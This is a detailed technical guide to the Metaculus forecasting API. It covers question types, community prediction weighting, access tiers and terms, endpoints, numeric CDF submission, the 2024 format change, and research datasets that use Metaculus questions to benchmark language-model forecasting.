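# The Metaculus API: programmatic access to forecasting questions and predictions

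## What is the Metaculus API, and who may use it?

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created it. Its main subjects are science, technology, health, geopolitics and artificial intelligence. It resembles a prediction market, but forecasters submit probabilities directly instead of trading, and Metaculus combines them.

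The Metaculus API lets a program read questions, the crowd's forecasts and the outcomes, and submit its own forecasts. An API (application programming interface) is a set of web addresses, called endpoints, through which programs read and send data. Each endpoint does one job, such as listing questions or accepting a forecast. With each request, the program sends a token, a secret string that identifies the account it is using. Ordinary accounts can read less now than when Metaculus launched the API in 2023.

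### The life of a question

Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the ones that go live. In its FAQ, Metaculus asks for wording that readers could judge the same way before and after the event. "When will the United States collapse?" fails that test, while a question about the country's score in a named report for 2050 passes. Only the written resolution criteria decide how a question resolves. The background text is there to help forecasters and normally doesn't affect the resolution.

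Forecasters may submit a prediction and revise it as often as they like between a question's open date and its close date. The resolution date is only an estimate of when the answer will be known. *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (RyanBeck, 2022) asked for the average yearly growth rate since 2020, with a separate part for each target year. The part for 2023 opened on 19 October 2022 and closed on 1 January 2024. Its scheduled resolution date was 30 June 2025, but the answer, 3.47%, was entered on 19 February 2025. The combined median of the first eight forecasters, in October 2022, was near 2%.

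Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and the *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* leave that decision to the company's "sole and absolute discretion." Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear. They did this with a question on the 2022 price of ransomware kits because Microsoft dropped the figure from the report that was supposed to supply it. They annul a question if the question itself is unclear even though the facts are known, such as one about when a fusion reactor would "reach ignition" that never defined ignition. Annulment has existed only since April 2023, so older questions of both kinds are labelled Ambiguous. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. Administrators can also correct a resolution later, and if an event settles a question early, they can move the closing time back to a point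 when the answer was still uncertain. A copy of the data can therefore go out of date even for resolved questions.

The simplest questions are binary and resolve Yes or No. One example is whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, which it did not. A multiple-choice question has several options, exactly one of which will be correct, and a forecaster's probabilities across them must sum to 100%.

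Numeric, discrete and date questions ask for a number or a date, and the forecaster gives a probability distribution over a range of possible answers. For example, a numeric question on US jobless claims in July 2021 resolved at 395 thousand. Discrete questions allow only separate values, such as the number of rainy days in New York in June. The question's author can leave either end of the range open, in which case the true value may fall outside it. A date question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved simply as later than 29 March 2022, the end of its range.

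Metaculus also combines questions into question groups and conditional pairs. A question group contains related questions on one page, and Metaculus scores each separately. Unlike the probabilities in a multiple-choice question, the crowd's probabilities in a group need not sum to 100%, even if only one of the outcomes can happen. A conditional pair joins two binary questions, a parent and a child. If the parent is "Will it rain today?" and the child is "Will it rain tomorrow?", forecasters give one probability for rain tomorrow if it rains today and another if it does not. Once today's weather is known, Metaculus annuls the half whose condition was not met and scores the other half as a normal binary question.

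### The community prediction

Most API users want the community prediction, a median of the crowd's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. To compute it, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest (1) to newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. On a question with 100 forecasters, the twelve newest forecasts carry about half the total weight. A dozen recent forecasters who agree can therefore pull the median most of the way to their view, though a single outlier hardly moves it.

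Forecasters can withdraw their forecasts, and by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. In the FAQ's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction becomes 50%, the midpoint of the remaining two forecasts. The earlier values stay in the record unchanged.

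Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. It also hides the prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. For the growth question above, this period lasted 30 days.

The Brier score is a common measure of how good such forecasts are. It is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the community prediction and 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction. The latter was a more elaborate forecast that weighted and recalibrated each user, and the company retired it in November 2024. These scores are not comparable with Brier scores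 from other sets of questions, because easy questions produce low scores for everybody.

### From informal use to an official API

Developers were using the API by 2020, well before Metaculus officially supported it. One early partner was Ought, a research organisation whose Python library Ergo could fetch questions and the crowd's forecasts. Ergo's Metaculus client logged in with a username and password. In an undated notice welcoming Ought, Metaculus promised outside developers a new way to connect "safely and securely."

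Metaculus officially launched its API in 2023. In *Officially Launching the Metaculus API*, a staff member who posts as christian (2023) announced access to aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. The exact launch date is uncertain because that page is dated 25 April 2023, while a shorter version from Metaculus has 15 February 2023 in its web address. One of these may be the date of a draft.

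At launch, anyone running a one-off analysis could start immediately without identifying themselves, christian wrote. People building an application had to email the company, explain who they were and what they wanted to build, and wait for a token. Early users who had logged in through browser cookies had until 1 June to switch. According to the documentation for version 1.0 of the API, dated 1 May 2023, the endpoints for questions and comments were open to anonymous readers, but the one that returned individual users' predictions required a login (Metaculus, 2023). So anyone could see the crowd's forecast, but not necessarily the forecasts of named people. The company added that access on some endpoints varied with a user's permissions.

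The same documentation warned that old code might stop working, and in autumn 2024 some of it did. Metaculus was rewriting its website and making the source code public. Before the change, christian's *Updates to Metaculus API* told developers to prepare for a new data format. By 8 October 2024, a banner on Metaculus' *AI benchmarking warmup* (2024) announced that the open-source site was live.

Anyone can now read and run the software behind the site, but Metaculus supplies it with a test database of example content. The real questions and forecasts still come through the API, under the company's rules.

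### What a token returns in 2026

Every request now needs a token. The developer behind Glama's *Metaculus MCP Server*, a tool that connects AI assistants to the API, tried a request without one on 12 July 2026 and got the error "The API is only available to authenticated users." But tokens are much easier to get than in 2023. Any account holder can generate one for free in the account settings, without explaining a project.

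It is harder to establish what that token returns. In answer to "Does Metaculus have an API?", the Metaculus FAQ says only that the documentation "is still being worked on." The site's public code repository contains an official specification, but the fullest account of the access rules is second-hand, from the same developer, who went through the specification in July. The table is based on that account.

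| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No token | Nothing |
| Ordinary token | Question texts; the user's own forecasts, scores and comments; community predictions on about 50 questions |
| "Bot Benchmarking" tier, free on request | Community predictions and resolutions on about 250 open and 250 resolved questions |
| Special permission, requested through the same form | Downloads of the forecast data behind a question |
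| Special permission plus approval for the particular project | Downloads of a whole project, such as a tournament |

An ordinary token gives access to community predictions for only 50 questions, which is too few to be of much use for research. Access to resolutions also seems to be limited, since the higher tier extends it along with access to community predictions. The developer does not explain how Metaculus picks the 50 questions. Metaculus also does not publish how many requests a program may send before the server starts refusing them.

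An earlier guide to the Metaculus API, which was on skills.sh, a directory of instructions for AI agents, by March 2026, describes broader access. According to the guide, a program with any token can request community predictions, with no mention of a cap, and can download the data for a single question. Only two actions need further permission: downloading an entire project, which is limited to site administrators and approved users, and selecting particular people's forecasts by user ID, which is limited to approved users. The guide also says a program can read all the public comments on a question. By July, according to Glama, accounts with restricted access could read only their own comments and those of Metaculus staff.

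Wherever the two accounts differ, the July one describes less access than the March one. Metaculus may well have tightened the rules in between, or the March guide may simply have left the limits out. The July account is safer to plan around because it is later and its author attributes each limit to the official specification. It is still one developer's reading, and the rules have changed at least once since 2023. Anyone designing a study should check the current specification and apply for the higher tier before writing much code.

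### What users may do with the data

A token gives access to data, but the terms of use limit what users may do with that data. According to the specification's summary of those terms, as reported by Glama, users need prior written permission from Metaculus to train, evaluate or otherwise develop AI models with API data. Any commercial use needs a separate written agreement.

The ban on evaluation affects far more people than the ban on training. Testing how well a language model forecasts old Metaculus questions is an evaluation in any ordinary sense of the word, and the rule as reported makes no exception for academics. Yet Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasters, whose bots have to read the questions, so the developer concludes that a bot may use questions as context for live forecasts. This is a sensible inference, but it is not a statement by Metaculus. The "Bot Benchmarking"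 tier suggests that the company is willing to let people test AI systems on its questions. It is unclear whether admission to the tier counts as the written permission that the terms require, so a researcher would do well to ask Metaculus by email.

Republishing Metaculus data passes it to people who never agreed to the terms. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that tests AI systems on forecasting questions, obtained explicit permission from Metaculus to redistribute its questions in published question sets. Researchers who want to release a dataset alongside a paper should expect to ask for the same permission, whichever tier their data came from. It is less clear whether they need permission for something as small as a table of 20 community predictions in an appendix.

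## How does a program read questions and submit a forecast?

To forecast the open yes/no questions in a Metaculus tournament, a program needs a token and a few endpoints. One endpoint lists posts, another returns a single post in full, and others accept forecasts, withdrawals and comments. A post is an item in Metaculus's feed that contains a single question, a question group, a conditional pair or a notebook (an article with nothing to forecast).

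### Finding a question

The program begins with `GET /api/posts/`, which returns 20 posts at a time by default. GET is the type of web request that reads data. The type that sends data is POST, which has nothing to do with Metaculus's posts. Filters go at the end of the address, so `GET /api/posts/?statuses=open&forecast_type=binary` returns only open binary questions. These are the most useful parameters in Metaculus's documentation of the endpoint:

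| Parameter | Effect |
|---|---|
| `statuses` | Keeps posts that are `upcoming`, `open`, `closed` or `resolved` |
| `forecast_type` | Keeps one type, such as `binary`, `numeric` or `group_of_questions` |
| `tournaments`, `categories` | Keep posts from one tournament or subject, such as `metaculus-cup` or `nuclear` |
| `not_forecaster_id` | Leaves out posts that a given user has already forecast |
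| `order_by` | Sorts the list; `-published_at` puts the newest first |
| `with_cp` | Adds community predictions |
| `include_descriptions` | Adds the background, resolution criteria and fine print |

Both `with_cp` and `include_descriptions` are off by default. Without `include_descriptions`, a bot may forecast from titles alone, even though only the resolution criteria decide the outcome. For question groups, `with_cp` adds the community prediction for just the top three questions, and the program must fetch the post to get the rest.

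The API has no text search, according to Glama. To find every question that mentions Taiwan, a program has to download the list and search it locally. Each page of results includes the address of the next one under `next`, and the program follows these until `next` is empty. New posts can push older ones onto a later page during the download, so the program should check for duplicates. A program that sends requests too quickly gets error 429 and should wait longer before each retry.

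### Post IDs and question IDs

The list gives an ID for each post, but a forecast needs the ID of a question. The program finds it by opening the post. Here is the request for RyanBeck's question group on world economic growth, with the relevant piece of the reply:

```
GET /api/posts/12663/

{
  "id": 12663,
  "group_of_questions": {
    "questions": [
      { "id": 12664, "label": "2023", "type": "numeric" },
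      ...
    ]
  }
}
```

The post's ID is 12663, and the ID of the question about 2023 is 12664. If a post holds a single question, the question's ID is under `question` instead. A conditional pair has two question IDs, under `question_yes` and `question_no`.

Confusing post IDs with question IDs is a common error because the two are often the same when a post holds one question. Post 3530, about deaths from COVID-19, contains question 3530. Code that sends the post ID instead of the question ID can therefore pass every early test and fail on its first question group. The website adds to the confusion because the number after `/questions/` in a page's address is the post ID. If the wrong ID belongs to another open question, the forecast could go to that question without any error.

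### Reading the crowd's forecast

Each question has an `aggregations` object, which holds the crowd's forecast computed in several ways. The community prediction is under `recency_weighted`, and a version that weights all forecasters equally is under `unweighted`. Each has a `latest` entry and a `history`. An entry covers a period of time and gives the number of forecasters, the centre of the crowd's forecast and an interval around it.

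In the growth question's history, one entry from late October 2022 lasted about five hours. It has a `forecaster_count` of 8 and a centre of 0.4675, with an interval from 0.418 to 0.514. The centre and the interval's endpoints are positions on the question's range, where 0 is the bottom (−5%) and 1 is the top (10%). The centre is therefore a growth rate of −5 + 15 × 0.4675, or about 2.0%, and the interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.7%. The resolution in the same reply, 3.4668, is already in percent, so subtracting the unconverted centre from it gives a meaningless result.

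Programs can also misread forecasts on binary questions, because the `forecast_values` field lists the probability of No before the probability of Yes. In the test data for *Issue/4466/api access/manual testing* (lsabor, 2026), a proposed addition to Metaculus's code, a 70% chance of Yes appears as `[0.3, 0.7]`. A program that takes the first number as the probability of Yes would read that forecast as 30%. The example code in the March guide to the Metaculus API avoids this error by reading `centers`, which holds the probability of Yes.

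`latest` may be empty because the program left out `with_cp`, because the account doesn't have access to that question's community prediction, or because the question is new and Metaculus is still hiding the prediction. People may already have made forecasts in these cases, so the post's `nr_forecasters` field is a better way to check whether anyone has.

### Sending a forecast and withdrawing it

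To give a binary question a 63% chance of Yes, the program sends this:

```
POST /api/questions/forecast/

[{ "question": 12345, "probability_yes": 0.63 }]
```

The square brackets make this a list, which the endpoint requires even for one forecast, so a single request can cover a whole question group or both halves of a conditional pair. A successful request returns code 201 and an empty object. Code 400 means something is wrong with the request, and code 405 means the question is not open, according to the forecasting page of Metaculus's documentation.

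A multiple-choice forecast replaces `probability_yes` with `probability_yes_per_category`, which pairs each option with a probability:

```
{ "Democratic": 0.5, "Republican": 0.3, "Other": 0.2 }
```

The probabilities must sum to 1. Copying the option names from the question's `options` field is safest, because a similar field, `all_options_ever`, also includes options that Metaculus has since removed.

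A forecast can have an `end_time`, after which Metaculus withdraws it automatically, so old forecasts don't stay active if a bot stops running. To withdraw a forecast immediately, the program sends `[{ "question": 12345 }]` to `POST /api/questions/withdraw/`.

### Comments and downloads

Many bots also publish their reasoning as comments. `POST /api/comments/create/` takes the text, the post ID (as `on_post`), whether the comment is public or private, and whether to attach the user's latest forecast. A bot therefore needs the question ID to submit a forecast and the post ID to comment.

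Researchers with permission from Metaculus can get more than the latest numbers by requesting `GET /api/posts/{postId}/download-data/`. This returns a ZIP file of CSV tables, including one that describes the question and another that holds the forecasts. Comments and scores are optional.

By default, the download leaves out some data points to keep the file small. Setting `minimize=false` keeps those points, which is better for studying how a forecast moved from hour to hour. The download also includes only the recency-weighted forecast of the crowd unless the request names other methods. The `include_bots` option recalculates the crowd's forecast with bots included.

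### Numeric forecasts

For a numeric question, the program must submit a probability distribution as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each value, the probability that the outcome is at or below it.

Metaculus divides the question's range into *N* equal intervals. *N* is 200 for most numeric and date questions, and the question's `inbound_outcome_count` field gives the exact number. The program sends the value of the CDF at every interval edge, including both ends of the range, for a total of *N* + 1 values, usually 201. The values are numbered from 0, and value *k* is the CDF at position *k*/*N*.

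On an ordinary linear scale, the position of an outcome *x* is

$$\text{position} = \frac{x - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, an outcome of 40 is at position 0.4, which is index 80 in the list. Date questions work the same way once the program converts each date to a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

#### A worked example

It is easier to start from a few percentiles and draw straight lines between them than to choose all 201 CDF values directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the outcome is at or below 25, 25% for 40, 50% for 55, 75% for 70 and 95% for 90. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and both bounds are closed, meaning that the outcome cannot fall outside them, so the CDF must start at exactly 0 and end at exactly 1.

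There are 30 intervals between 40 and 55, and the CDF has to rise by 0.25, so each step is about 0.0083. The program fills in the other stretches the same way.

Metaculus also requires every step to be at least 0.01/*N*, which is 0.00005 when *N* is 200. A forecaster who considers some stretch of the range impossible would break this rule, because the CDF would be flat there. The standard remedy is to mix 99% of the forecaster's CDF with 1% of a uniform one, which spreads probability evenly across the range:

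$$F_{\text{new}}(k) = 0.99\,F(k) + 0.01\,\frac{k}{N}$$

The uniform part rises by exactly 0.01/*N* at each step, and the forecaster's part never falls, so every step meets the minimum. The ends stay at 0 and 1. For our forecaster, the result looks like this:

| Outcome | Index | Original CDF | CDF after mixing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0520 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.2515 |
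| 55 | 110 | 0.50 | 0.5005 |
| 70 | 140 | 0.75 | 0.7495 |
| 90 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.9495 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

The change is tiny for a forecast as broad as this one. It matters more to someone who is certain that the outcome will be above 20, because their forecast will still put 0.2% below 20 (40 intervals at 0.00005 each).

#### Open bounds

A forecast must assign at least 0.1% probability to outcomes beyond each open bound, so the first value must be at least 0.001 if the lower bound is open, and the last value at most 0.999 if the upper bound is open. A forecaster who sees a 3% chance of an outcome above the top of the range would end the list at about 0.97.

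The mixing formula changes slightly to make room. When both bounds are open, the code in the March guide uses

$$F_{\text{new}}(k) = 0.988\,F(k) + 0.01\,\frac{k}{N} + 0.001$$

Even a forecaster who puts nothing outside the range then starts at 0.001 and ends at 0.999.

#### The maximum step

No single step may exceed 0.2 × 200/*N*, which is 0.2 on a standard question. The limit used to be 0.59. Metaculus announced the lower limit for the spring 2026 bot tournament in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, to match the limit for website users. It promised bot builders some time to adapt before enforcing the new limit, and expected it to affect only a small minority of forecasts.

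The new limit makes those few forecasts noticeably wider. On our scale from 0 to 100, each interval is half a unit wide. Under the old limit, a forecaster could put 90% of the probability into two neighbouring intervals, which together cover one unit. The new limit spreads the same 90% over at least five intervals, or two and a half units.

The guide's code repairs steps that are too large, but the repair can distort a forecast badly. It cuts the oversized step to 0.2 and then scales up the other steps inside the range to restore the total. Suppose a bot puts 60% on one interval and spreads 40% thinly over the rest of the range. After the repair, that interval has 20% and the rest of the range has about 80%. The code gives no preference to the neighbouring intervals, where the lost probability would presumably belong. A bot that puts most of its probability on one number should spread it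 over nearby values before running this code.

#### Discrete questions

A discrete question has fewer intervals, one for each possible outcome within the range. With ten outcomes, the CDF has 11 values, and each outcome's probability is the size of its step. In an example from Metaculus's documentation, the CDF is 0.35 after the fifth outcome and 0.6 after the sixth, so the sixth outcome has a probability of 0.6 − 0.35, or 25%. This step is allowed even though it exceeds 0.2, because the maximum for ten intervals is 0.2 × 200/10 = 4. The maximum has no effect on questions with 40 or fewer outcomes, since it is then at least 1. With ten intervals, the minimum step rises to 0.001.

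#### Logarithmic scales

Some questions have a range too wide for a linear scale to be useful. The COVID-19 question ranged from 200 to 100 million deaths. On a linear scale with 200 intervals, the first interval would have covered all values up to about 500,000.

Metaculus puts such questions on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A question is logarithmic if its `zero_point` field contains a number, and linear if the field is empty. Writing *z* for the zero point, the position of an outcome *x* is

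$$\text{position} = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{x - z}{\text{min} - z}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{\text{max} - z}{\text{min} - z}\right)}$$

The guide's code uses a longer formula that simplifies to this one. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 with a zero point of 0, an outcome of 10 is at ln 10 / ln 1,000, which is exactly one third. Its index would be 66.7, which falls between two of the 201 values, so the program has to interpolate.

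On the COVID-19 question, the halfway position is about 141,000 deaths. A program that overlooked `zero_point` would read the same position as 50 million. The request would still be valid, so Metaculus would have no reason to reject it. A programmer can easily catch this error by converting a few positions back into real units before sending the forecast.

### The 2024 format change

When Metaculus rewrote its website in 2024, it renamed many of the fields that older code relied on and moved others inside the `question` object. christian's notice to developers listed the changes, including these:

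| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `community_prediction` | `question` > `aggregations` > `recency_weighted` |
| `possibilities` > `type` | `question` > `type` |
| `resolution` | `question` > `resolution` |
| `active_state` | `status` |
| `close_time` | `scheduled_close_time` |
| `number_of_forecasters` | `nr_forecasters` |
| `page_url` | Removed; programs build the address from `id` |

Some values changed along with the field names. For instance, the status `OPEN` became `open`, so a program that used the right field with the old value `OPEN` would find no open questions.

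The way to send a forecast has changed since 2023, although according to christian, code that sent data to Metaculus would keep working without modification. In a copy of the version 1.0 documentation on Rust Digger, programs send `{ "prediction": 0.9 }` to `/api2/questions/7871/predict`, where 7871 is the question's number. Today's request goes to a different address and puts the question's number in the body. Examples from 2023 are therefore a poor starting point for either reading questions or forecasting.

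The old `api2` addresses still worked after the rewrite, at least for reading. In March 2025, `GET /api2/questions/12663/` returned RyanBeck's growth question in the new format. The response included `cp_reveal_time`, the time when the community prediction becomes visible, although christian had listed that field as removed. It is unclear whether these addresses still work in late 2026. The current documentation uses addresses that begin with `/api/`, and new code should too.

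### The forecasting-tools package

Most people who write a bot in Python can skip much of this work by using forecasting-tools, a free package by Benjamin Wilson that Metaculus recommends to bot builders. It turns the API's requests into ordinary Python commands. PyPI's *forecasting-tools* page from 2025 shows how to fetch a question by its web address, collect all the open questions in a tournament, and post a forecast or comment with one command each. The package also includes ready-made bots and builds the CDF for numeric questions.

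Its 2025 version accepts binary forecasts only between 1% and 99%, although the API's documentation allows any probability from 0 to 1. It also applies some filters on the user's computer after downloading the questions. Unless the user specifies how many questions to return, it checks only one page of results and may miss some that match.

Rounding caused a subtler error in a discrete question with a range from 0 to 20. The obvious answer was that 12 countries had joined a treaty, but 12 fell exactly on the edge between two intervals, and the package put most of the probability on 11, according to a bug report in Metaculus's code repository. Two developers wrote separate fixes. A bot builder can catch errors like this by printing the probability of each outcome before sending the forecast.

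Keeping forecasting-tools up to date matters because Metaculus uses the package to pass on rule changes. When the maximum step fell to 0.2, users only had to install the new version. Many seem slow to update. The latest version, 0.3.7, came out on 14 November 2026, but pepy.tech's *forecasting-tools* page shows that the older 0.2.92 accounted for 47% of downloads over the last quarter. Those figures include automated downloads, so a few bots that reinstall the package on every run could explain much of that share.

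## How have researchers used the data, and what can go wrong?

Researchers mostly use Metaculus data to test how well language models can forecast. Resolved questions have known answers, and the community prediction provides a human benchmark. The results depend heavily on which questions researchers include and what point in time they take the community prediction from.

### Building a dataset

Researchers usually start by requesting every post with `statuses=resolved`. They then drop questions that Metaculus annulled or resolved as Ambiguous, since these have no outcome to score. Most also set a minimum number of forecasts or forecasters, because the combined forecast of three people is a weak benchmark. Finally, they choose the point in time from which to take the crowd's forecast.

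Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built an early example, the Autocast dataset, from all the available questions on Metaculus and two other platforms, about half of them still unresolved (*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*). Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with 48,754 questions from five platforms and kept 5,516 binary ones, 2,081 of them from Metaculus (*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*).

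Three newer datasets use Metaculus alone. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents FOReCAst, which tests both answers and confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, which pairs questions with news headlines. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the errors of three language models.

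| Dataset | Size | Minimum activity | Time of the crowd's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocast, Zou and colleagues | 6,707 questions | None | Last forecast before closing, with the full history included |
| Halawi and colleagues | 5,516 binary questions | Manual removal of questions with few forecasts | Up to five dates per question |
| FOReCAst, Yuan and colleagues | 2,256 questions | 100 forecasts | Just before resolution |
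| EvolveCast, Yuan and colleagues | 1,613 question–headline pairs | 100 forecasts | Before and after a piece of news |
| Spiro | 568 binary questions | 20 forecasters | Not stated for the main comparison |

FOReCAst requires at least 100 forecasts, while Spiro requires at least 20 forecasters. These minimums can't be compared directly, because one person can forecast the same question many times. In March 2023, the average Metaculus question had 206 forecasts from 88 people. At that ratio, 100 forecasts would come from about 43 people, roughly twice Spiro's minimum.

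FOReCAst has 1,758 binary questions, three times as many as Spiro found, even though Spiro used a looser rule. Spiro also dropped questions without a community prediction, which may explain the difference. If so, Spiro's sample depended partly on which predictions the API returned.

Only two of the five papers say explicitly that they used the Metaculus API. Halawi and colleagues took basic information from it and copied the resolution criteria from the website. Spiro used the old `api2/questions/` address and reports that it needed no login. The EvolveCast paper mentions "public APIs" without naming them, and the other two papers name the platforms they used.

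Repeating Spiro's download would be harder under the current access rules, because even the "Bot Benchmarking" tier covers only about 250 resolved questions. For research on individual forecasters, Metaculus gives researchers private data on request, according to niplav, the developer of the forecasting dataset library Iqisa.

The `statuses=resolved` filter can also bias a dataset. For example, a question about whether people will land on Mars by 2030 can be in a dataset built in 2026 only if it resolved early, which nearly always means the answer was Yes. A model could do well on such questions by answering Yes whenever the deadline is far away. Selecting questions by their scheduled closing date before checking how they resolved avoids most of this problem.

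### When to read the crowd's forecast

One question in Halawi and colleagues' collection asked whether AI doctors would replace human doctors by the end of 2023. They did not. The crowd's forecast rose slightly over the question's life, so its Brier score got worse:

| Share of the question's life elapsed | Crowd's forecast | Brier score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.073 | 0.073² = 0.0053 |
| 50% | 0.087 | 0.087² = 0.0076 |
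| 90% | 0.102 | 0.102² = 0.0104 |

The score nearly doubles, although all three forecasts were good. A bad forecast changes an average score far more. For example, the same collection has a question on whether the COP26 climate summit would finalise the "Paris Rulebook" by 16 November 2021. The crowd's forecasts at the same three points were 6.3%, 7.4% and 13%. The rulebook was finalised in time, so those forecasts score 0.878, 0.857 and 0.757.

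Across many questions, the crowd's forecasts usually become more accurate as resolution approaches. In 2023, Metaculus's track-record page showed a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 for the community prediction averaged over each question's life, but 0.092 at resolution. A researcher could therefore make the crowd look much better or worse on the same questions by choosing when to measure its forecasts. The difference of 0.034 is slightly larger than the gap between Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system (0.179) and the crowd (0.149) on their test questions.

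The page also gave scores of 0.112 for forecasts one month before resolution, 0.127 for six months before and 0.145 for a year before. These scores cover different sets of questions, since only 334 questions had been open long enough to have a forecast from a year before.

The fairest comparison gives the model and the crowd the same date and the same access to news. Halawi and colleagues did this at up to five dates per question. With times measured in days, date *k* was

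$$t_k = t_{\text{open}} + (t_{\text{close}} - t_{\text{open}} - 1)^{k/5}$$

For a question open for 101 days, the dates fall about 3, 6, 16, 40 and 100 days after it opens. Most are early because questions tend to be busiest then, and because many resolve long before they close. The researchers skipped any date after the resolution.

Spacing the dates evenly between opening and resolution, though simpler, would reveal part of the answer. Suppose a question runs from January to December and asks whether something will happen by the end of the year. The halfway date is at the end of January if it happens on 1 March, but in early July if it never happens. A model given the date of its forecast would therefore have a clue to the outcome. The percentages in the AI doctors table have this flaw, which does no harm in an illustration but would be a problem in a test.

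### Results from 2025 and 2026

FOReCAst tested 13 small models, the oldest of them GPT-2 from 2019. On binary questions, the best answered 67% correctly, and larger or newer models did not reliably do better. None of them is anywhere near the best models of 2026, so the dataset is now more useful than the results. (By the paper's count it has 2,256 questions, but the totals for the three question types add up to 2,246.)

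Anyone who reuses FOReCAst should also be careful with its "Brier score", which measures a model's confidence against the crowd's instead of against the outcome. If *P* is the probability that the crowd gave to the correct answer, the target confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log_2(P/0.5)}}$$

When the crowd's forecast is 50%, the target is 0.5, but when the crowd is certain and correct, the target is only 0.73. A model that was equally certain and correct would lose points for overconfidence. These scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

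EvolveCast tests whether models change their forecasts sensibly after news. Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment on a Metaculus question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and picked the one most similar to it. A model then forecast the question with and without that article's headline, and the researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the crowd's.

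The best of six small models matched the direction of the crowd forecast's change (up, down or unchanged) 35% of the time. When the researchers asked directly which way the headline should move the forecast, the best result was 49%. They conclude that models often identify the right direction but adjust their forecasts too little.

The first figure may understate the models' ability. As written, the paper's formula tracks the probability the crowd assigned to the correct answer, while the models give the probability of Yes. Unless the code converts one into the other, a model that agreed with the crowd would seem to move the wrong way on every question that resolved No.

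Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question, without news search. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, against 0.084 for the crowd. The crowd's score is close to the one Metaculus reports for forecasts at resolution, so the crowd had probably seen months of news that the models lacked.

Spiro's main finding is that the models make similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this correlation comes from scoring the models on the same outcomes. For example, two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 0.5 too low on every Yes and 0.5 too high on every No. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that shared outcomes don't explain all of the models' correlation,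 if the earlier work measured errors the same way.

In a second test, Spiro looked for signs that the Metaculus crowd had drifted towards the models' views after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro found no clear effect across 179 questions, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

### Questions about AI

Metaculus has no single, obvious set of AI questions, so the results depend on which categories researchers choose. One analysis in 2023 used a single AI category, found a Brier score of 0.237 for the crowd, and called this close to chance. In a reply published on 30 May 2023, Metaculus (2023) used three categories for AI within computing and computer science, plus a fourth for a series of questions on forecasting AI progress, and found a better score of 0.207.

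A program can make the same kind of selection by using the `categories` filter and removing duplicate posts. The category names date from before the 2024 rewrite, so it is worth checking the current names first.

The larger set had 64 resolved binary questions and 88 about numbers or dates. Metaculus scored the numeric and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a distribution as a series of yes/no forecasts ("Will the answer be at or below *x*?") and averages their Brier scores over the range. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly.

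The crowd clearly knew something about the numeric questions, but its Brier score of 0.207 on the binary questions is harder to interpret. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* separately estimates the crowd's score at 0.210, the same score a forecaster would get by giving 54.2% to whatever ended up happening. Metaculus replies that even excellent forecasters get such scores on hard questions. Someone who correctly gives events a 30% chance will average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the company's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

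Metaculus is right that the score doesn't show a badly calibrated crowd. But forecasts that stay near 50% are little help to a reader who wants to know what will happen in AI, however well calibrated they are. The crowd also did worse when forecasting further ahead. In the single AI category, its score in 2023 was 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. The last figure is slightly worse than always answering 50%, but it is based on only 13 questions.

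When Metaculus assessed its own product, a reader asked for the data to check the work. Metaculus replied, "You may want to have a look at our API!"

Spiro's paper has newer figures, though they cover technology in general. On 16 technology questions that resolved before November 2022, the crowd's forecasts were on average 25 percentage points too high. On eight that resolved later, they were 8 points too low. Forecasters may have become more cautious about technology and then been surprised by it, but eight questions are too few to establish that.

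All these numbers come from questions that have already resolved, which are mostly short-range. In March 2023, only 50 of the 199 questions in the AI category had resolved. Across the whole site, only eight binary questions had a crowd forecast from five years before resolution. The track record is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the 2040s will be, including many of the forecasts on advanced AI that people often quote.

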